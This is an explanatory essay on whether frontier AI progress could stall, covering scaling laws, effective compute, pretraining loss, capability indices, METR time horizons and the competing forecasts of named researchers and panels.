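# Whether frontier AI progress could stall, and why security plans should not depend on it

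## What drives frontier AI progress and what would count as a stall

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models converse, write software and work through problems in mathematics and science. The models that qualify change every few months. GPT-4 was one in 2023, and by late 2026 OpenAI's frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers have improved these models quickly for several years, partly by spending more on computing and partly by finding better ways to use it. Nobody knows how long they can keep this up. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, says that between now and 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

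### How developers make and use a model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, code and other material. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of that material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

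The most important post-training method here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for completing them well. The reward can reflect human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can also come from automatically checking whether the answer is right or the code runs, which lets developers train on very many tasks without a person marking each one.

Inference means running the finished model, and inference compute is the computing power it takes. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more of it on hard problems and get better results. Developers also surround the model with software, known as a harness or scaffolding, that lets it browse the web, run programs and keep notes. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access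 to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. A developer who gets little from one stage can therefore look for gains in another.

### From inputs to effective compute

The inputs to frontier AI progress are compute, data, methods, researchers and money, and they depend on each other. Money pays for chips, electricity, data and salaries. Researchers use compute to find better methods. Pretraining consumes mainly compute and data, while post-training has required a lot of human labour, though developers now replace some of it with synthetic data. AI systems also do a share of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track that share, along with how a lab allocates its compute. Allocation matters because chips used to serve customers are unavailable for training the next model.

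Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Effective compute multiplies that number by gains in efficiency. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, a developer who adopts it has in effect tripled its hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, estimates how fast the components of effective compute have grown over the past decade. Each year, computing per dollar improved about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grew about 2.5-fold, and algorithms became about three times as efficient. Their product is 11.25, which the study rounds down to tenfold growth a year. The uncertainty in these estimates is large, and it compounds when they are multiplied. One estimate the study cites puts efficiency gains alone at about sixfold a year.

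Since the factors multiply, weakness in one of them leaves the rest at work. The numbers below are illustrations and not forecasts.

| Illustrative case | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow fast | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | about 10 months |
| Compute slows | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | about 18 months |
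| Both slow | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold | about 34 months |
| Neither grows | none | none | none | never |

If a developer's hardware budget stopped rising, better chips would still increase its compute roughly 1.5-fold a year. With continued efficiency gains, its effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. The resulting gain in capability depends on how quickly returns diminish. In a simple case where every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to a capability score, progress would run at about 56 percent of its former speed, which is a marked slowdown but far from a plateau. If efficiency gains slowed as well, the figure would be about 30 percent. That combination is plausible because researchers need compute to test new methods, so a chip shortage could slow growth in both compute and efficiency.

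### What the measures of progress capture

Arguments about the pace of AI progress rely on three measures: pretraining loss, capability indices and time horizon. These measures can show different trends over the same period.

Pretraining loss is the average error of a base model in predicting text it has not seen. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each step the model assigns a probability to the word that comes next. Suppose it gives "really" a probability of 0.10, "like" 0.50 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average, 2.0, is the loss. A better model that gave the same words 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10 would have a loss of about 1.5. Loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 7.4 for the weaker model and 4.6 for the better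 one. It can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing among.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should adopt this as a shared yardstick. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his reasoning is that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. The drawback is that loss registers nothing that happens after pretraining. It is also hard to compare between companies, whose models split text into different units and learn from different data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone who watched only that line would have diagnosed a plateau during years in which reasoning models transformed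 what AI could do. (The line has since turned: Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026.)

A capability index scores the finished model instead. It combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, because each one is useful for only a limited time. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The top models then all score near the maximum, so their scores stop rising even if the models are still improving. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the underlying trade-off. A test whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive only to models near that level, while a test that mixes easy and hard questions covers a wider range but has few questions at any one level, so its results are noisy.

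The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of them, and models score higher by doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 at its medium setting scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

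A capability index can measure progress that loss does not capture. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores are 127 and 149, and much of the gap came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. At an unchanged loss, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point annual gain of the best open-weight models. Ivanov is unsure whether the ratio holds for the leading companies' closed models. Even so, the result is evidence against treating flat loss as proof of a plateau.

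Indices cover only abilities that someone has turned into a benchmark. The statistical model behind an index also determines the size of a point, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 150. Scores from different indices are also not interchangeable. Anthropic maintains its own version, the AECI, which adds many internal benchmarks, and the reference entry *Epoch AI* warns against comparing AECI scores directly with Epoch's.

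Time horizon has a more intuitive unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A 50 percent time horizon of two hours means that the model would complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. It does not mean that the model can work for two hours before it fails. METR calculates the figure from over a hundred software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

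METR (2026) cautioned in January that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. The error bars have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction, and they widen as the best models run out of tasks they fail. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still report that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Progress could also stall on work that calls for judgment while models improve rapidly at work that a computer can check, such as coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot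 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Slowdown, plateau and halt

People use the word "stall" for different events. In a slowdown, progress continues at a lower rate. A fall in the yearly ECI gain from 14 points back to 6 would be a slowdown. In a plateau, gains stay close to zero for a long period. In a halt, developers or governments decide to stop development, whether or not further progress is technically possible.

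Halts can be partial. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's suggestion that labs adopt the same series of ceilings, defined by loss and other metrics. Each lab would stay below a ceiling until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further. A limit on loss alone would leave other routes to better models open. Ivanov calculates that such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress if the open-weight pattern held for closed models.

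It is hard to tell during a stall whether it is temporary or lasting. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model of March 2025, ran from about 142.6 to 147.3. That range is wider than the 3.5 points the frontier gains in an average quarter, so a quiet quarter or a single disappointing release is weak evidence of a stall. A plateau would become the better explanation after perhaps a year of flat scores. Lulls can also end abruptly in a capability jump, a gain within months that would have taken much longer on the earlier trend. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the larger o1 scored 142.7 that December. Part of that difference is due to size, but the 6 points equal a full year of progress at the pace of models without reasoning.

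The cause of a stall affects how long it might last and what continues in the meantime. Technical causes include a shortage of useful data and diminishing returns from existing methods. A single discovery could remove them, but nobody can predict when it would come. Economic causes, such as investors losing patience or delays in electricity supply, would slow the largest training runs first. Existing chips would keep running, and researchers could continue to make them more productive. A law or an agreement among companies could also cause a stall, but it would bind only the parties it covers, and the people who imposed it could lift it.

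The best models could stop improving while the ones most people can afford continue to catch up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, even without further growth in investment, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, also spreads existing abilities. Progress could also appear to stall to the public while a company's internal models keep improving, because companies use some models internally before releasing them or without ever doing so. OpenAI's loss figures, for example, include an unreleased model that is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

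These distinctions affect practical decisions for anyone who defends a network, a power grid or a state. Protective measures have a lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it in place, and a defender who waits to confirm a stall, or waits for one to end, may have used up that time. Some measures are low-regret, meaning they are worth their cost whether AI progress is slow or fast, but others are worthwhile only at a particular pace. Whether frontier AI progress will stall is therefore a separate question from whether security plans may assume that it will.

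## Why some experts expect a stall and others do not

People who forecast a stall mostly accept that frontier AI has advanced quickly, but they argue that the conditions behind the advance cannot last. People who forecast continued progress reply that developers can work around the loss of any one condition. Few authors set out either position in full, so each list of premises below combines the arguments of several people.

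### The case for a stall

1. Each gain in capability costs more than the last.
2. Developers are running short of good human-written data, and text written by AI is a poor replacement.
3. AI does not earn enough to justify what companies spend on it.
4. Investors will respond by spending less, and growth in computing power will slow.
5. Better methods will not make up the difference.

Kebande (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, argues for the premises about cost, data and revenue in *The End of AI Exponentiation*, and describes a "bubble-like instability" in AI markets. The premise about better methods has received the least defence, although without it the argument leads only to a slowdown.

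Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, explain why gains keep getting more expensive. They are approximately power laws, so every further cut in loss by a given percentage needs the same multiple of compute. If the multiple were ten, three successive cuts would take 10, 100 and 1,000 times the original compute. Better chips and algorithms absorb part of the increase, and higher spending has covered the rest. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware investment has grown 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Five more years at that rate would multiply spending by almost 100, taking a company that spends $10 billion a year on hardware today to nearly $1 trillion. Growth that fast has to end at some point, though nobody can say when.

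Research may also become harder as a field matures, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Later ones can require larger experiments or more failed attempts. Genewein and colleagues include this among the main bottlenecks they consider, although they lean towards continued progress.

They call it undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply of new text that could improve them, and cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade. Images, audio and video would last longer, but people cannot produce those fast enough either. Developers could train models on text that other models write, but Kebande warns that each generation could then inherit and amplify the biases of the one before, while the training material becomes less varied.

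Kebande's paper reviews published findings and adds no new measurements. Its chart is presented as evidence of friction from 2025 onwards, but the recent models listed there (Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3) all date from 2024. The chart is therefore weak evidence about progress in late 2026. The paper's arguments about cost and data do not depend on the chart.

### What the AI100 panel concluded

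The most prominent recent statement about the limits of scaling appears in *AI Goes Mainstream*, the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026. Stanford University has run AI100 since 2014, and every five years a panel of experts answers the same 12 questions about the state of AI. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired this report's 12-person panel, whose members include Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker.

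The AI100 panel uses "scaling" to mean building AI systems with ever more compute and data. It credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, according to the takeaways listed in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. It also concludes that scaling is running into constraints on both inputs. New high-quality data is scarce and the compute for frontier models is too expensive, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*.

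The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning to take over as the sources of progress, and says the frontier is already shifting towards reasoning and inference compute. Its last takeaway allows for progress continuing at the current pace, in which case people should expect the next five years to surprise them as much as the last five did. A reader who saw only the headline about scaling reaching its limits could easily mistake the report's forecast of a change in method for a prediction of a plateau.

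Relying more on reasoning and less on training would not remove the cost problem. A developer pays a large sum once to train each model, but pays for reasoning every time a customer asks a question. A model that writes ten times as many intermediate steps needs roughly ten times the computing for each answer. The shift could save money only if smaller models and better algorithms offset this increase.

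The panel says that "AI is not yet paying its way." Constantin reports the panel's finding that AI's economic effect does not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, even though investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms. The chipmaker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 percent of US stock market gains in 2025. The spending supports parts of the US economy, and the panel notes that it has raised fears of a financial bubble.

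Other estimates also suggest that economic returns have been low so far. Stanford's separate annual AI Index, according to Quartz, cites a Penn Wharton Budget Model calculation that AI has contributed 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The Index also cites a finding that experienced open-source developers worked 19 percent slower with AI assistance, but the trial tested models from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to current tools. The productivity estimate is limited because a technology shows up in economic statistics only after firms have reorganised around it. Low returns today are therefore compatible with rapid technical progress and high returns later. They still matter to a forecast of a stall because investors may not wait that long.

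### Floridi's comparison with earlier bubbles

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, made the financial part of the argument in *Why the AI Hype Is Another Tech Bubble* (2024). He compared AI with five earlier episodes: the dot-com bubble, the telecom bubble, the Chinese tech bubble, the cryptocurrency boom and the tech stock bubble. He found that in all of them a potentially disruptive technology appears, speculation runs ahead of what it can do, investors justify high prices with new ways of valuing companies, members of the public buy in, and regulation is inadequate. Floridi concluded that the AI bubble would burst and recommended ways to limit the damage, such as a focus on sustainable business models and real applications.

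Apart from the disruptive technology itself, everything on Floridi's list is a feature of a market or its regulation, so the comparison supports a forecast about share prices and funding more directly than one about capability. The internet kept growing after 2000 even though investors lost fortunes on internet companies. AI differs from the early internet in that each new frontier model has needed more capital than the one before, which helps the stall argument. A crash would quickly affect AI research if developers still depended on outside money at the time. Floridi accepts that AI could be transformative, and he does not predict that its technical progress will end.

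### The claim that language models are the wrong design

Other researchers think no language model, however large, could become artificial general intelligence (AGI), even with unlimited money and data. AGI means a system that matches human ability across almost all cognitive work.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known holder of this view. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed systems that learn an internal model of how the world behaves and plan by simulating the results of their actions. In talks from 2023 he also argued that errors accumulate as language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand,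 an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37 percent of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1 percent of the time.

The calculation is valid, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models recheck earlier steps, and a failed software test can alert them to an error they had missed. The growth in METR's time horizons since 2019 would have been very hard to achieve if errors accumulated as the formula implies. LeCun's broader claim about world models does not depend on the formula.

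Another version of the objection is that today's models may be unable to form new concepts from raw experience, an ability that has driven much of human science. They learn mainly from human abstractions, since people wrote most of their training text. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. They think it could make individual systems level off near human ability, though large groups of such systems might still far exceed what one person can do.

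They also report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe will not reach human-level AGI without additions. Models still need something close to unlimited working memory, the ability to keep learning after training, and more reliable decisions in interactive settings. Large teams are working on all of these. The recipe is also changing. Over the past year, elaborate later stages of training have begun to match and overtake general pretraining in compute use. Anyone who argued in 2022 that text prediction alone would not suffice may have been right, but developers have since added much to it.

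Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, goes further than LeCun. At a Harvard panel in September 2026, he put the probability of AGI at zero, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback program at Anthropic, replied that people and models differ in experience, not ability. If Kernion is right, richer training environments could close the gap, whereas on Archer's view they would improve models without ever making them general. Archer nevertheless called himself "super excited" about AI, and a model that never reaches AGI could still become far better at writing software or finding security flaws.

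### Who predicts a plateau

| Who | What they expect to weaken | What they expect next |
|---|---|---|
| AI100 panel | Gains from adding data and training compute | A change of method, towards reasoning, better algorithms and smaller models |
| Kebande | Exponential growth through scaling | Continued progress under tighter constraints, with more weight on agents and reasoning |
| Floridi | Investment and company valuations | A financial crash, with no forecast of a technical plateau |
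| LeCun | The advance of language models towards human-level intelligence | A change of method, towards systems that model the world |
| Archer | Any route to AGI | A permanent limit short of AGI, with useful AI below it |

None of these authors predicts a plateau for frontier AI as a whole. Archer comes closest, with a limit short of AGI, but that limit could be far above today's models. Kebande's paper describes "a transitional phase" in which progress continues, although its title suggests an ending. To predict a plateau, a forecaster has to combine Floridi's crash with the data shortage and assume that new methods will also fail. Each is possible, but all three together are less likely than any one alone, and the forecaster can't claim these authors' authority for the combination.

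### The case for continued progress

1. Progress has several inputs, and developers can use more of one to make up for less of another.
2. Researchers have at least one candidate remedy for every known bottleneck.
3. The main trends have continued through repeated predictions of their end.
4. Developers already hold stronger models than they have released.
5. AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves them.

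The fullest statement of this case from 2026 is *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein and colleagues. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means a system more capable than large organisations of people. Genewein and colleagues think it possible that the pace of the past decade will continue without major blockers until at least 2030. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would increase about 1,000-fold in three years and 10 billion-fold in ten.

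Its argument rests on four routes to more capable AI. Developers can keep scaling compute, data and models; find new designs or training procedures; organise many AI agents into groups that divide up work as a company does; or use AI to improve AI. The routes run in parallel, and a gain on one may help the others. If scaling stopped producing gains, developers would have a stronger reason to work on new designs.

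This kind of substitution has already happened. OpenAI's o3 far outscored GPT-4o at about the same pretraining loss, mainly because of reinforcement learning. Lorica also describes Anthropic's concern that a safety policy limiting pretraining would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better ways to train. The same reasoning applies to a shortage.

The proposed remedy for the data shortage is to use more computing to create training data. A model produces many attempts at a problem, then spends extra computing on searching, checking and improving them, and developers train the next model on the best results. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in a similar way, by playing against itself and learning from moves it had first improved through search. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that naive training on a model's own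 output leads to a performance plateau and even degeneration, which is Kebande's worry, but they argue that improving the output first avoids this. The method works best where results can be checked, for example against the rules of a game or with a software test. How well it works for judgement, strategy or writing is much less certain.

Having multiple routes helps only if they can fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four had a 40 percent chance of failing by 2030. If the failures were independent, the chance that all four would fail is 0.4 to the fourth power, or about 2.6 percent. But they are not independent, because improved training data, agent groups and automated research all use large amounts of computing, so a collapse in investment would hurt every route at once. Substitution is a good answer to a specific shortage, such as a lack of new text, but a weaker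 answer to the stall argument's fourth premise, the loss of funding.

The past year's results support the claim that trends have persisted, and they count against forecasts of a plateau by the end of 2025. The results that Genewein and colleagues attribute to recent systems include a proof about solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that break down in finite time. They also include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One system moved a codebase of 500,000 lines to a different programming language in under two weeks. Another found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that let a user gain privileges.

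OpenAI already has an unreleased model ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public frontier could advance for some time even if training stopped improving tomorrow. That model is evidence about the next few months, but little evidence about 2030. According to Lorica, OpenAI's Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Pachocki knows of results that outsiders do not, but his company also benefits when investors believe him.

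Genewein and colleagues make more cautious claims than the premises above. They treat the strength of each bottleneck as an open research question and do not claim that the remedies will suffice. They write that the current paradigm may "equally" reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. They conclude that nobody can rule out continued acceleration, which is a good reason to prepare for it, but they do not predict that it will occur.

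### What surveys of researchers add

Surveys suggest that many researchers accept parts of both cases. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047, compared with 2060 when the same question was asked a year earlier.

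The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they should be compared with care, but their results are compatible. A researcher who doubts that scaling is enough can still expect machines to overtake people within a few decades if they expect new methods to arrive. The AI100 panel's position is close to this. The 13-year change in a single year also shows how tentative researchers' dates are, and both surveys predate the results of 2026.

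Repeated surveys of the same people make such changes easier to interpret. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one set up by the Forecasting Research Institute to cover AI capabilities, adoption and impact. Its co-authors include Philip Tetlock, known for his research on forecasting, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued, along with Sayash Kapoor, that AI is a "normal technology". On that view, AI will have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and societies will have time to adapt. The view is mainly about how fast society absorbs AI and is compatible with models that keep improving, although some people count Narayanan among those who expect a stall.

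### Where the forecasts part

Much of the dispute is about how capability responds to effective compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, any slowdown in compute growth slows progress too. If capability grows in proportion to compute, progress is itself exponential and can slow somewhat without anyone noticing. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between. They read the quick saturation of benchmarks in recent years as a sign that capability has grown faster than linearly over time. Part of that speed came from exponential growth in compute, so the trend does not show how much capability another tenfold increase would add. To find out, researchers would need to compare the gains from successive tenfold increases, using a measure whose units mean the same thing at every level.

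One question about the supply of inputs is whether shortages will arrive together. People who expect continued progress count on AI revenue to pay for more AI, but the AI100 panel's finding on returns suggests that AI does not yet earn enough to do so. Falling prices complicate revenue growth. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between 5-fold and 13-fold a year since 2023. If customers pay a tenth as much for each task, they must buy more than ten times as many tasks before revenue grows. Demand may well rise that much, but it has to do so every year. Public consent is another input, and it could be withdrawn even while money is plentiful. US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to Constantin. The Harvard Crimson reports that Anthropic's chief executive called in September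 for developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up.

Forecasters differ most widely about automated research. AI that speeds up its own development could in theory produce growth whose rate keeps increasing. Naam (2026) is sceptical of this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. But automated research could replace some of the progress lost to slower spending even if it didn't cause runaway growth, so someone can doubt an explosion without expecting a stall. Genewein and colleagues identify two limits on automated research. Digital researchers have to wait for experiments and for factories that make better chips. They also need a reliable way to judge whether a new system is better, and nobody has one for general abilities beyond the human level. If the second limit holds, research would speed up in areas where a computer can check the results and much less elsewhere.

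The remaining disagreement is about what to learn from the past. Floridi looks at investment booms, most of which ended badly. Those who expect progress to continue look at AI experts' forecasts, which have often been too low. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, asks why the field's insiders underestimated how far developers could scale the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It uses the previous AI100 panel's 2021 predictions as its example. Past underestimates do not guarantee that current forecasts are also too low, because even a trend that eventually ends will have outlasted any premature predictions of its end.

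Archer also accuses people who forecast superintelligence of "a lack of historical awareness of how science progresses", and compares them to physicists of the 1700s who believed that their field was nearly complete. But those physicists underestimated how much remained to discover, and anyone who predicts a stall because they think AI has used up its good ideas risks the same mistake.

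## Whether returns to larger models are running out

Returns to larger models have diminished for as long as anyone has measured them. They would stall progress only if they fell below the pattern researchers have measured so far, or if the next gain cost more than anyone will pay. Outsiders had little evidence on this until recently because the leading companies kept their pretraining results secret. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a history of their models' loss.

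### The scaling law

A scaling law for pretraining usually has this form:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

- L is the pretraining loss.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable.
- C is the training compute.
- A is a positive constant that depends on the data, the model design and the unit of compute.
- a is the exponent, which sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

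The term A·C^(−a) is the reducible loss. Suppose a is 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 11 percent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, which here is 2^20, or about a million. A modest change in a greatly changes the compute required.

| Exponent a | Cut in reducible loss from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
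|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 percent | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.10 | 21 percent | about 1,000 times |
| 0.15 | 29 percent | about 100 times |
| 0.30 | 50 percent | about 10 times |

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues published the first influential laws of this kind in 2020, with an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Their formula had no floor E, so the exponent described the fall in the whole loss. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law with a floor and separate terms for model size and data. They concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and beat a model four times its size that had used about the same compute. Their fitted values imply an exponent for compute of roughly 0.15. Both laws describe data and methods that developers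 have since replaced.

Neither law has a point at which improvement stops, although the same percentage cut is a smaller absolute amount each time. A developer who finds better data or a better design also starts a new curve with a different A, and perhaps a different exponent.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted the same kind of curve to success at tasks. They gave 128 grade-school mathematics problems to a family of small open models, the largest of which had 12 billion parameters. They replaced the loss with the negative logarithm of the pass rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. With a single attempt, the exponent was about 0.12 and the floor about 2, which means the pass rate would never exceed about 14 percent, however much compute a developer used. With many attempts,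 the floor disappeared and the exponent rose to about 0.3. Frontier models now solve nearly all problems of this kind. The single-attempt floor applied to one family of models trained in one way, and a plateau on one curve is weak evidence about what a different training recipe could do.

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked how far ahead such a curve can forecast. They could usefully predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most compute only from models trained with at least about a hundredth as much. At the pace in the Google DeepMind study, effective compute grows tenfold a year, so in three years it would grow a thousandfold, ten times beyond that range.

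### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A small gain in accuracy can make a model much more useful for long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability pⁿ, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time is n = ln 0.5 / ln p. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 percent, a gain of less than one percentage point, increases that length about tenfold, from about 69 steps to about 693.

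This is the formula LeCun used, and it has the same weakness of ignoring a model's ability to recover from mistakes. It also assumes that steps are independent, whereas real errors come in clusters. A model that misunderstands an assignment will go wrong throughout, and better accuracy on individual steps would not prevent that. The scaling law also does not specify how much a fall in loss raises p, so the example shows how a small gain could have large effects, but not that it does.

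A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that a small reduction in loss can come with a much longer time horizon. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum discussion, puts the 50 percent time horizon of GPT-4o at 9 minutes and that of GPT-4.5 at between 30 and 40 minutes, although GPT-4.5's loss was only about 3 percent lower. However, one participant believes that OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 on written-out reasoning, which would account for part of the difference.

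### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI's series, which Pachocki published on 22 November 2026, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, held out of training. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). Its last column converts each loss, L, into e^(−L), the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token.

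| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40 percent |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 41 percent |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42 percent |
| The model whose mathematical results Pachocki calls groundbreaking | about 0.76 | 47 percent |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent |

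Cotra and Denain, at METR, fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. This ratio is uncertain because a few models from a single year determine the second line. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from fourfold to tenfold, depending on the fitting method.

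Going from a loss of 0.76 to Pachocki's next range would take around three years at the earlier rate and five or six months at the later one. Pachocki's expectation about that range comes from experience, not a formula. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

The flat years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are as informative for forecasting a stall as the fall that ended them. Press reports of a "wall" in late 2024, during this period, had some basis in fact. Within about 18 months, however, OpenAI's pretraining was improving faster than before.

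### What could explain the acceleration

If compute grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law predicts that loss will fall by slightly less each year. A sudden steepening like the one in OpenAI's curve therefore means that compute or efficiency grew much faster than before, that OpenAI changed what it was doing, or that the measurement is misleading.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the bend in METR's fit as OpenAI catching up after a delay. In this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its computing power and its list of untested improvements kept growing. It then solved the problem with a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, close to the bend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months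 after Spud. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time to follow Spud with one or more larger runs that used the computing power it had accumulated. gw thinks METR should have included this explanation and that any alternative has to improve on it.

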